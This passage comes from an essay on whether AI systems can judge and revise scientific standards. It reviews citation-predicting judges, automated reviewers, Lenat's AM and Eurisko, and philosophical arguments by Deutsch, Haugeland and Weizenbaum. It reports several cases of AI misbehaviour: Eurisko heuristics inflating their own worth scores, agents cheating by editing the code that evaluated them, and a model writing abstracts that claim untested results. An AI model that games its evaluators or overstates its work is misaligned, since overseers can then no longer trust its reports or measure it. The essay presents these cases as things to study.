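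The researchers then compared the trained Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. Three other language models voted on which idea would attract more citations. The larger Thinker won 81.5 per cent of these comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. It also won an average of 54.2 per cent of comparisons with the three voting models' own ideas, up from 30.3 per cent before training.

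Much of the improvement did not depend on citation data. When an ordinary language model replaced the Judge during training, the resulting Thinker still won 73 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. Learning from citations added 8.5 percentage points.

No person rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Tong and colleagues give as a reason to trust the vote that the three voting models together had predicted citations with 84.4 per cent accuracy on pairs of real papers. But those papers described work that researchers had done, whereas the Thinker writes abstracts as if its proposed experiments had succeeded. It claims in one abstract that its method recovers more correct answers, and in another that its system reduces reasoning errors, although neither had been tested. A voting model preferred the first abstract partly because it was "better-branded". Training a model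 against a judge of abstracts could therefore teach it to promise more, much as training on approval can make wrong answers more persuasive.

### Do models propose what researchers go on to do?

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' research proposals with papers that people later published, between January and August 2026. The study covered four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. Language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps and can use tools, searched a collection of the literature in these areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals. The researchers tested six language models and gathered more than 90,000 proposals.

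One score measured how far proposals and papers cited the same earlier work. Another compared the ideas. A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another then checked which headings matched. Rarer matches counted for more, according to the formula

weight = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the 2026 papers that matched another 2026 paper under that heading. In research on machine-learning systems, 28 per cent matched another paper's problem but only 4 per cent matched another's approach. The weights are therefore 1.8 and 4.6, so sharing an approach counts about two and a half times as much as sharing a problem.

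Researchers in the same area often have different ideas, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect match. Zhong and colleagues used the similarity of the 2026 papers to one another as the human level. On average, the proposals reached 26 per cent of that level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

The models' proposals matched the papers more closely on problems than on solutions. One 2026 paper dealt with a network made of many specialised parts, which runs slowly when it has to keep fetching parts from storage. The paper's solution was to retrain the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal identified the same problem but suggested fetching the right parts in advance, without changing the network. Another proposal from the same language model matched the paper's solution.

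A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that nobody has tried. To investigate this, Zhong and colleagues gave eleven experienced reviewers 192 documents without saying where they came from. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers. Some documents in each half had a match in the other half, and some did not. Two reviewers scored each document.

| Average score out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
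|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The proposals were nearly as well presented as the papers, but reviewers scored them much lower for expected success, by 15 points among matched documents and 26 among unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

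The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The gap in overall rating was 11 points in both groups, so it did not widen when proposals had no match. The blinding was also imperfect, because reviewers labelled the work as AI-generated in 86 per cent of reviews of AI proposals, compared with 39 per cent of reviews of papers. A reviewer who suspects that a machine wrote a proposal may expect it to fail. Also, nobody ran the experiments to check the reviewers' predictions of success.

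Agreement with later research also turned out to be a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings, 22.5 overall against 46.9 for the best-rated model. Vague proposals may be easier to match.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Both studies treat the community as if it had a single taste. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the tastes of individual researchers, mainly in quantum computing. In their system, a language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The scores are the same for every researcher but the weights can differ, much as they do for the two scientists in Kuhn's account. The system can also add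 conditional rules for preferences that no fixed set of weights can express, such as valuing novelty only in proposals that state their assumptions clearly.

Few researchers have time to compare hundreds of proposals, so the system starts from weights for a typical researcher. Fan and colleagues used hindsight to learn these weights. During training, a "teacher" model was given what happened after each proposal, including results, later papers and citations. It used this to correct the scoring instructions and rules of a "student" model that was given only the proposal. A correction could require better evidence for claims of novelty, for example, but an automatic check rejected any correction that gave away the outcome.

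Seven researchers in quantum algorithms then each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the system adjusted its weights and rules to fit their choices. Each researcher also judged 10 more pairs as a test. The test score, with a maximum of 1, gave more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. The full system scored 0.693. A language model that was given the same 15 comparisons and asked to predict the rest scored 0.479.

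Almost all of this success came from the typical weights, which scored 0.680 before any personal adjustment. Personal adjustment added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons, which is weak evidence that the system had learned anyone's individual taste. The typical weights came from the verdicts of a panel of language models, not from a survey of scientists. When Fan and colleagues started from Scientific Judge instead and made the same personal adjustments, the score was 0.644. In this small group, predicting citations was a less useful starting point than the typical weights for predicting what researchers wanted to work on.

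The clearer finding is that two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, so no single ranking could have agreed with both. Kuhn thought such differences were useful to science. If every scientist followed the same rule, they would all take up a new theory at once or all ignore it, whereas different judgements spread the risk. If many laboratories relied on one model trained on the average verdict, they would lose some of that protection.

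### Systems that review their own work

King describes two AI systems that generate research and also decide which of their results are worth keeping. The AI Scientist carries out a computational project from the first idea to a written paper, then runs a simulated peer review. Co-Scientist uses several agents to generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses.

The AI Scientist's reviewer is a language model that fills in a conference review form, giving scores for qualities such as soundness and contribution, an overall rating, and a decision to accept or reject. Its developers compared its decisions with the real ones for 500 papers that people had submitted to ICLR in 2022. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on accepted and rejected papers, was about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The developers estimated that human reviewers would score 66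 per cent, based on an experiment in which two committees judged the same submissions.

The reviewer therefore came close to human performance mainly because human reviewers often disagree with each other. Its agreement with them on human-written papers also doesn't show that it can judge the AI Scientist's papers, which may have different faults. People usually know when they have invented a result, but a language model can invent one in an otherwise careful paper.

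Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with an Elo tournament, a method that chess organisations use to rate players. Agents debate two hypotheses and declare a winner, whose rating rises while the loser's falls. The change is larger when the result is a surprise. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76 per cent chance. This gives every hypothesis a rating without requiring each one to meet every other. But the ratings only summarise the agents' verdicts. If the agents always preferred the longer hypothesis, the tournament would produce a precise ranking by length.

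The developers checked the ratings against difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. But correctness is only part of what makes a hypothesis worth pursuing. The developers also asked specialists to assess the system's output. Those assessments come closer to measuring whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing, but they covered only a small number of research goals.

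Other evidence is a reason to be cautious about automated judges of ideas. Zhong and colleagues cite recent studies in which language models disagreed with experts about novelty, were worse than experts at comparing proposals, and rated unsound ideas as sound.

### Two projects graded by their original authors

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, grade the agent's work. This method avoids both automated judges and ordinary peer review, which Kirgis and colleagues consider overstretched and inconsistent.

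The researchers did this with two submissions to NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress towards answering the research questions.

Two cases cannot establish how often agents fail in this way, and Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence. A paper's authors may also undervalue an approach that differs from their own, but they are well placed to notice when an experiment runs correctly and still does not help answer the question. An automated reviewer that reads only the agent's finished paper could more easily miss this, because the agent chooses which question the paper appears to answer.

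The failure also fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that models recognised a community's problems far more often than they arrived at its approaches. In both studies, the hard part was turning a good question into work that would answer it.

### Is this how scientists learn taste too?

Tong and colleagues defend their method by citing David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant, who described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. On this view, a model learns from the scientific community as every young scientist does. McMullin had likewise said that people learn to weigh standards by watching other scientists judge.

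The defence is strongest where the community's verdict depends on testing. Researchers who build on a method find out whether it works, and they tend to stop citing methods that don't. Citations therefore carry some information about a method's worth that no single reader could get from an abstract, and a model that predicts citations well may have learned part of that information.

But Hume's argument concerned only qualified judges. A citation count gives every citing paper equal weight, whether its author tested the result, copied the reference or cited the paper to criticise it. The method would follow Hume more closely if it gave more weight to citations from researchers who had reproduced the work.

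Young scientists also learn from the reasons behind a verdict and from watching their own experiments fail. Kepler trained among astronomers who mostly rejected a moving Earth, but he could compare their opinion with observations of the planets. Scientific Judge can't check its labels against anything else. If it preferred the less cited of two papers for an excellent reason, it would get a reward of 0, and training would make that reasoning less likely.

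Norton imagines a community that judges theories by reading entrails, and his example shows the limit of the defence. A model trained on that community's verdicts could predict them perfectly, but it would choose terrible theories. Real scientists do much better than entrail readers, but the training method contributes nothing to the difference because it copies whatever taste the community has.

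Widespread use of such a judge could make the community's verdicts less informative. If laboratories and funders chose projects by predicted citations, ideas that the judge ranked low would rarely become papers that could earn citations. The next judge would then learn from a record shaped partly by its predecessor's rankings. Tong and colleagues recommend that these systems assist human judgement instead of replacing it, which would slow this process as long as people sometimes overruled the systems.

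## Programs that revise their own standards

Scientific Judge learned to predict citations, and nothing in its training could have led it to treat citations as the wrong target. Scientists sometimes give up a standard they were trained to use. Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, and a recent system built from language models, partly did the same.

### How scientists change their aims

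In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan described a common view that scientists settle disagreements about theories by appealing to shared methods, and disagreements about methods by appealing to shared aims. On this view, nothing can settle a disagreement about aims, because there is no higher standard to appeal to.

Laudan replaced this hierarchy with a network in which theories, methods and aims can each give people a reason to change the others. Medical trials show how a discovery can change a method while the aim, finding drugs that work, stays the same. Researchers once tested a drug by giving it to patients and seeing whether they got better. Then they learned that patients often improve because they expect to, so they began giving some patients a dummy pill for comparison. When they learned that a doctor's expectations can also affect the results, they stopped telling the doctors who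 had received which pill.

Facts can also count against an aim, and Laudan described two ways this happens. The aim may turn out to be unattainable. Many early scientists wanted theories that were certainly true, but a general law covers endlessly many cases and nobody can check them all. The aim may also conflict with what scientists do. In the eighteenth century, many claimed to accept only what they could derive from observation, yet their best theories of electricity and heat relied on invisible fluids. A few writers pointed out the conflict and argued that scientists could legitimately guess at hidden causes and test the consequences, and most scientists eventually agreed.

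Neither criticism depends on a higher aim. But Laudan accepted that his tests gave no reason to prefer one aim over another when both were attainable and both fit what scientists do. An astronomer who mainly wants accurate tables and one who mainly wants to know the causes could go on disagreeing.

### AM's search for interesting mathematics

Lenat wrote his first program, AM, in the 1970s. Like BACON, it followed rules of thumb, but it looked for interesting mathematical concepts rather than laws or explanations. It started with 115 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and the union of two sets, and 243 rules of thumb, which Lenat called *heuristics*. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and gave reasons for doing them. AM did the task with the strongest reasons first. Others rated how interesting the results were, and each concept had a numerical "worth"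 that affected how much attention AM gave it.

*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) gives two examples of these rules. One is to take an operation on two things and use the same thing for both, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. The other is to look for inputs that make an operation produce an extreme result. For the operation of listing a number's divisors, this means looking for numbers with very few divisors.

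Other heuristics then lead the program to sort the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by how many divisors they have. No number has zero divisors and only 1 has exactly one, so those groups are too small to pursue. The numbers with two divisors are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, which are the primes. Those with three are 4, 9, 25, 49 and so on. Surprisingly, these are all perfect squares, and their square roots are the primes.

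Lenat's program AM had no definition of a prime at the start. It looked at extremes, dropped very small groups and followed up surprising patterns because Lenat thought these were good ways to find interesting mathematics. AM could add to its concepts, but it could not change those standards.

### Where did AM's discoveries come from?

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that readers could not tell how AM had made its discoveries. Lenat's descriptions of the program were not always consistent. He had presented AM as a simple loop that applied general heuristics, but parts of it seemed more complicated. Some rules also looked as if he had written them with a particular discovery in mind, in which case he deserved some of the credit for it.

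In the same issue of the journal, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave a different account of AM's success, based on how it represented concepts. Lenat had set out the main idea a year earlier in *EURISKO*. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could turn this into the definition of a list of lists, a sensible concept, just by replacing "set" with "list" throughout.

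Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs. It did well because Lisp can express many mathematical ideas briefly, so small changes to one useful definition often produced another. He also thought AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had given it the concept of a *bag*, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Combining a bag of two identical marks with a bag of three gives a bag of five, so the operation of combining bags is already very close to addition.

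This explanation doesn't answer every complaint about how Lenat had described the program, and it reduces the credit due to AM's standards of interest. If a large share of small changes lead to worthwhile mathematics, even crude standards will seem to work well.

The same explanation accounts for AM's decline. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and changing a word or two in a definition that long rarely produced anything useful. AM also needed new heuristics for the subjects it had reached, such as number theory, but had no way to create them.

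### Eurisko and rules about rules

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as another kind of concept, so it could use its heuristics to change its heuristics. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, many of which were more than a page of code. Over six years Lenat broke them into small labelled parts, such as one for what to print at the end. The average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the program's changes to its heuristics began to make sense again.

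In one experiment, Eurisko tried to generalize a heuristic it had often used successfully by changing "and" to "or" in the heuristic's condition. The new version's condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was useful no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's condition, and another was never to change the main connecting word anywhere. Since most of these rules were probably too strict, Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It kept the rule about "and" and "or", along with a variant of one of the others.

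Eurisko went further than ECHO or IBE-Eval could, because it changed how it worked in response to evidence. But it rated the new rules by their worth and usefulness, and Lenat had defined both.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and wrote design rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules could explain a result, it designed new fleets to test those rules against each other. The worth it gave to energy guns fell from 500 to 100, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Its separate score for how useful it had been to study energy guns fell only from 500 to 400.

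Eurisko's fleet of 96 slow, heavily armoured ships won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of its designs illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still worked. One of these was to choose options that were nearly extreme. Eurisko designed a fast fleet with no armour and won again in 1982.

The battles tested Eurisko's rules independently of its own evaluation of them, but they measured only success in the game. Under the game's rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes rather than principles of naval design.

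Eurisko's heuristics could exploit the scores that the program relied on. One of the first heuristics it wrote soon had a worth of 999 out of a maximum of 1,000. Lenat found out why only when he watched it run. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Another new heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. Heuristics could also change the program's ordinary code, including any safeguards in it, so Lenat put a small part of the program where the rest could not alter it.

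Lenat also steered the program himself. After about every 12 hours of machine time on the game, he removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning the tournament and Eurisko about 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone.

In mathematics, where it had no opponent to beat, Eurisko considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours. Both the program and the people who checked its work rated 200 of them interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians might have left little for a program like Eurisko to find, or that he had organised its mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

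### Searching for the objective

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to invent objectives during a search for faster ways to solve 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem has many conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to find values that satisfy them all.

The researchers wanted a solver that worked well on large problems, but testing a solver on those takes a lot of computation. Small problems take less, but a solver that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000. Any objective that is practical to compute is therefore a proxy for performance on large problems. The researchers wrote the first objective, which used a solver's results at several sizes to predict its speed with 2,000 variables. One language-model agent then wrote more objectives, while others planned and wrote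 new solvers. By the end, the system had 42 objectives and 414 solver designs.

It combined the objectives by a vote in which an objective counted for more if it agreed with the others. The measure of agreement, *Kendall's tau*, is the share of pairs that two objectives put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. An objective's weight is proportional to

max(median agreement with the others, 0) × 0.9^age

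where age is the number of rounds since the system created it. Suppose that four objectives of the same age rank four designs:

| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, C, B, D | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0 |

Objectives 1 and 2 rank the designs the same way except for the order of B and C, so they match on five of the six pairs, and their agreement is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. Objective 4 ranks almost every pair differently from the others and gets a weight of zero. Under each objective, a design scores 0 for first place, 1/3 for second, 2/3 for third and 1 for fourth, multiplied by the objective's weight. The totals are 0.08 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.58 for C and 1 for D, so A is chosen because it has the lowest total.

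If only objective 4 measured what the researchers wanted, the vote would rank the best design last. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger. In their experiment, a group of 23 similar objectives held 74 per cent of the weight. A *meta-agent* compared the objectives with the research goal and could adjust their weights, but its changes increased the group's share to 90 per cent. The same language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the new objectives and acted as the meta-agent, so it could easily have made the same mistake in both roles.

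The objectives improved in one clear way. Early ones predicted performance on large problems from results on smaller ones, while later ones gave more credit for large problems that a solver had solved. One design, which nobody had tested on more than 320 variables, ranked second out of 414 under the researchers' original objective but 172nd in the vote.

The design that won the vote needed a median of about 655,000 steps to solve new problems with 2,560 variables. The original solver, even after tuning, had not solved half of them in 25 million steps, so the new one was more than 38 times faster by this measure. To find out how much the changing objectives had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran further searches from the original solver, each producing 166 new designs. The table shows the largest problems each search learned to solve at least half the time.

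| Objective used in the search | Variables |
|---|---|
| Changing objectives, with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Changing objectives, without the meta-agent | 905 |
| The researchers' original objective, first run | 2,560 |
| The researchers' original objective, second run | 640 |

The original objective produced both the best and the worst result. Its first run also found the fastest solver in the study, at about 497,000 steps. One or two runs of each kind are too few to show which approach is better on average, but they show that a large improvement was possible without changing the objectives.

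All the problems in the search were "planted": the researchers had generated each one around a hidden solution. On 52 problems of another kind, with 640 variables, the vote's top design needed about 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original. No objective could have rewarded success on these problems during the search, because the tests did not include them.

### The regress of standards

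Zhang and colleagues considered using a single "meta-objective" to judge the objectives, but rejected it because it would only move the problem of choosing an objective, and of preventing solvers from gaming it, "up one level". They instead used a group of objectives, which still depended on things the system could not change, including the research goal, the tests and the voting rule. When the researchers gave the agents more freedom in early experiments, some agents cheated by changing the code that evaluated them.

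The general problem is a regress. To judge whether a standard is good, a program seems to need a second standard, and a third to judge the second, and so on. If the chain stops, nothing in the program justifies the last standard. In Eurisko, the chain stopped at the program's protected code and Lenat's daily inspections.

Laudan's answer for science was that scientists can use theories, methods and aims to correct each other, so none of them has to be the final standard. The philosopher John Worrall objected in 1988 that some principles of evaluation must stay fixed. If scientists could change all of them, he argued, nobody could tell whether a change was an improvement. For instance, a scientist who compares an aim with scientific practice already assumes that the two ought to agree.

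In *Machines Learning Values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen discusses the regress for machines that would learn their values because human values are too complicated to write down. Judging one *final* value, which an agent pursues for its own sake, against another seems to require a further standard, but then that standard would be the final one. Petersen proposes a "miktotelic" machine, from Greek words for "mixed" and "end", that would start with many simple final values and blend them into a complex one. It could adjust each value in light of the others, so it would not need a higher value to judge them by.

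Suppose that a program judges explanations by their accuracy, scope and simplicity, and measures simplicity by counting words. As an explanation of winter, "Demeter is sad" scores very well on simplicity but badly on accuracy and scope. If the shortest explanations keep scoring badly on those two, the program's existing values alone give it a reason to change how it measures simplicity, perhaps by counting assumptions instead of words.

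Petersen's machine could also remove the conflict by giving accuracy less weight, a weakness it would share with Mangan and Palmer's proposed network. To avoid this, it would have to give accuracy enough weight to resist the change, and Kuhn's problem of how to weigh standards would return. The proposal removes the need for a highest standard, but the result still depends on the values the machine starts with and how much weight it gives each one.

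The regress doesn't prove that machines are unable to revise their standards, because people also start with values they did not choose and still improve some of them. Whether a machine also has to choose its own aims, as Deutsch believes, is a separate question.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematics has an unusually firm standard of correctness. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, even when another program wrote the proof.

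If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether the accompanying explanation is persuasive or clumsy. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the ordinary mathematical one, but they don't have to trust the program that wrote the proof or know how it did so.

But Lean does not measure importance. If a program proved something new about where the Riemann zeta function cannot equal zero, mathematicians would care because the function's zeros are closely connected with how the primes are distributed. Lean would accept the proof just as it would accept a few-line proof that every number with exactly three divisors is the square of a prime.

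A programmer could try to measure a result's importance by counting how many later proofs use it. Like citation counts, this measure would favour useful tools, and it couldn't assess a new result until other people had built on it. It would also miss a proof that matters because it explains why something is true but isn't needed for other proofs. AM's heuristics were an attempt to judge mathematical interest without waiting for later work, and Lenat had to supply them. A mathematician deciding which of several hundred machine-written proofs to read first would still need that kind of judgement, because Lean checks only whether the proofs are correct.

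## Whether a machine can hold standards of its own

A program can apply, weigh and even revise a standard without holding it, because holding a standard means being committed to it as one's own. Several writers have denied, for different reasons, that machines can hold standards or that existing ones do. Deutsch objects that somebody else sets the machine's objective, while the philosopher John Haugeland objected that nothing matters to the machine. Either objection could apply to a system without the other.

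### Deutsch's objection to fixed objectives

Deutsch thinks a computer could do anything a human mind can. In his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues from the universality of computation, the principle that some program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can imitate whatever a physical object does to any level of detail. Brains are physical objects, so some program could create explanations as people do. Deutsch calls such a program an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

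He nevertheless thought that nobody knew how to write one. His argument, with some steps from a later essay, is roughly this:

1. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
2. They treat their aims in the same way. An idea about what to look for, or what counts as success, is a guess that they can improve.
3. A program that somebody has trained to meet a fixed, testable objective cannot consider replacing that objective.
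4. Such a program therefore cannot create explanations as people do, however well it meets the objective.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, illustrates the third step with chess. Since Alan Turing designed a chess program in 1948, programmers have made such programs stronger by narrowing their search to the moves most likely to lead to checkmate. A person can decide mid-game that an interesting position is worth more than a win, or invent a different game. A chess program plays well partly because its designers have excluded such ideas.

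The account of learning in the first step holds up well. A learner can guess a model of its surroundings and repair it when a prediction fails. It doesn't have to derive the model from observations, which would fit many other models too. This is useful to any machine that needs a model of the world, even one that never explains anything. Deutsch's claim in 2012 that AGI research had made no progress at all in six decades is more debatable. Programs that learn and search might be parts of a future thinking machine even if none of them can think.

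The third step is the weakest, because a training objective need not become the aim of the system that training produces. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who study prime numbers and adopt other people's children. Deutsch himself believes that creativity evolved because it helped people to work out what others were doing and copy them, and that for hundreds of thousands of years they used it for little else. If he is right, a process that rewarded copying eventually produced minds that could invent new aims, and it is hard to rule out that training a language model to continue human writing could do the same.

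Deutsch could reply that evolution shaped brains without scoring each thought, whereas a chess program scores every line of play against its goal. He thinks a constant stream of external rewards and punishments would be poison to creative thought. That is a reasonable objection to a system whose objective controls every decision, but it applies less clearly to a trained language model that receives no reward while it answers. Deutsch even considers evolving an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual world. His main complaint is that success would probably involve vast suffering, so he does not treat success as impossible.

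He also holds that nobody can specify the ability to create explanations the way programmers specify everything else a program does. The forum post *Creative blocks*, which quotes this passage from the full essay, calls him "pretty clueless" on the subject. The passage is partly right. If a programmer could list the correct explanation for every problem in advance, the program would have nothing left to discover. But programmers can specify a process, such as evolution, without specifying its results.

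### What would convince Deutsch?

Since 2012 Deutsch has become more positive about what AI can do, but he has not changed his mind about what it is. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast episode, he said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed and that he hoped they would improve further. He also called their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He illustrated the difference with a gardener who has no fixed idea of what a garden is and keeps forming new ideas of what this one should be while working on it.

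In the podcast, he said that the sign of progress he wanted was a published theory of what general intelligence is, one that would let anyone who wrote a program with the properties it described make an AGI. He could see no sign of one.

David Deutsch has also accepted a test of general intelligence based on what a machine does. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a public event on 24 September 2025. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agrees that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.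 He says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that we recognise general intelligence in people through their stories.

The system's solution would be easier to check than its story of how it became curious about the problem. Wen and colleagues showed that a language model can invent quotations to support its answers, and it could just as easily invent such a story. Records of the work would be better evidence, because they could show which problems the system had considered and dropped, and whether anyone had told it to study gravity.

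Deutsch wants an AGI to be capable of disobedience, but disobedience alone would be poor evidence that it has standards of its own. A program that refused one request in ten at random would disobey without having any standards. Deutsch also sees a difficulty here, and jokes about a school that teaches disobedience and gives extra marks to pupils who skip the test.

### Does anything matter to a computer?

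Haugeland's complaint, in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), was that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about stories and conversation rather than scientific theories. His argument was roughly as follows:

1. To understand what people say, one has to grasp why it matters to them.
2. Only something with a life of its own, in which things can go well or badly, can grasp this.
3. Nothing matters to a computer in that way.
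4. A computer therefore does not understand what people say.

The second premise looks doubtful now that language models can often explain why a character in a story is upset. Haugeland's defenders would have to say that explaining something correctly is not the same as understanding it, and would then need some other way to recognise understanding. People can also grasp concerns they don't share, as when someone who finds chess boring sees why losing a championship would hurt.

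The third premise matters more for holding a standard, because being committed to something includes caring about it. An astronomer whose prediction fails may be embarrassed, lie awake and spend months looking for the mistake, while a program may only record a larger error value. Haugeland would want evidence that the failure mattered to the program as well as to its users.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed a related argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel, from *judgement*, which requires commitment to the world. Applied to explanations, his argument is this:

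1. To judge an explanation, one has to hold it answerable to the world itself, and not only to a description of the world.
2. Doing so requires caring whether the explanation is true and taking responsibility if it is false.
3. Existing computers process descriptions without this commitment.
4. They therefore reckon but do not judge.

His distinction suggests a test. Suppose a program earns points for fitting a table of planetary distances and periods, and Jupiter's distance was copied incorrectly. If the program only reckons, it will look for a formula that fits the wrong number. If it is committed to getting the planets right, it should suspect the table, ask for a new observation and give up points to correct the mistake.

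One success would not prove much, because the designers might have trained the program to check suspicious tables. It would be more convincing if the program also corrected for a broken thermometer, a misleading witness and a flaw in its own earlier work, without being rewarded for doing so. Smith objects to systems that lack commitment, but he did not define commitment as something only a biological brain can have. His view therefore allows that a machine could pass, though he would probably ask for a long record of responsible action rather than one good answer.

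### Weizenbaum on calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became known for ELIZA, a 1966 chat program that some users took to be intelligent. Their reaction disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers calculate and do not judge. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a passage that contains this argument:

1. A computer reaches its decision by logic alone, and only one result is possible.
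2. A process of that kind is calculation, not judgement.
3. A computer's decision is therefore not a judgement.

Always reaching the same verdict on the same evidence does not show that a machine isn't judging, since a scientist who did so would still be judging and may simply be consistent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but that randomness does not turn a verdict into a judgement. Deutsch remarks that an AGI would still be an AGI if its random numbers came from a fixed formula.

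Weizenbaum also made an argument that does not depend on what computers can do. He accepted that they could make decisions in court cases and psychiatry, perhaps sometimes correctly, but argued that they would do so on grounds no person should be willing to accept. He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

Better accuracy alone would not satisfy Weizenbaum. A machine would have to reach its verdicts on acceptable grounds, and people would need some evidence of its wisdom. Scientific Judge gave "brand power" as a reason for one of its correct predictions about citations, but a committee choosing between papers on their merits should not accept it. Weizenbaum wrote that people had no way "now" of making computers wise, which leaves open whether they might find one later.

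Berry concludes that some problems are uncomputable in an ethical sense, because a society decides that computers should not settle them even if they could. The case for this is stronger in a court, where a program's error could send someone to prison, than in astronomy, where a program might wrongly prefer one theory of galaxies.

### Ratti and the choice of β

A machine's designers may also leave so much of their own judgement in it that its standards are really theirs. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had worried about the opposite. He argued that computers were pushing people away from the centre of science, because nobody can translate what happens inside a neural network into familiar concepts. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, replies that the inside of the network is only part of the system. His argument can be put like this:

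1. Before training a system, people have to decide what they mean by vague merits such as "representative data" or "good performance". Ratti calls this *value specification*.
2. When these merits conflict, people have to decide which one gives way. He calls this *value choice*.
3. Both kinds of decision shape the system, however obscure its internal workings are.
4. Human values therefore remain central to automated science.

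Even economy has to be defined. Engineers who want a system that uses few resources might measure its running time, the number of arithmetical operations or the number of passes through the data. Values also conflict. Medical records from a poorly served area may make a dataset more representative but also have many gaps.

One of Ratti's examples is the *F-beta measure*, which scores systems that sort things into two groups, such as scans with and without tumours. It combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the system's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real tumours that it finds. The formula is

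*F*β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The person who uses the formula has to choose β. Its effect is easier to see when the same formula is written with numbers of scans:

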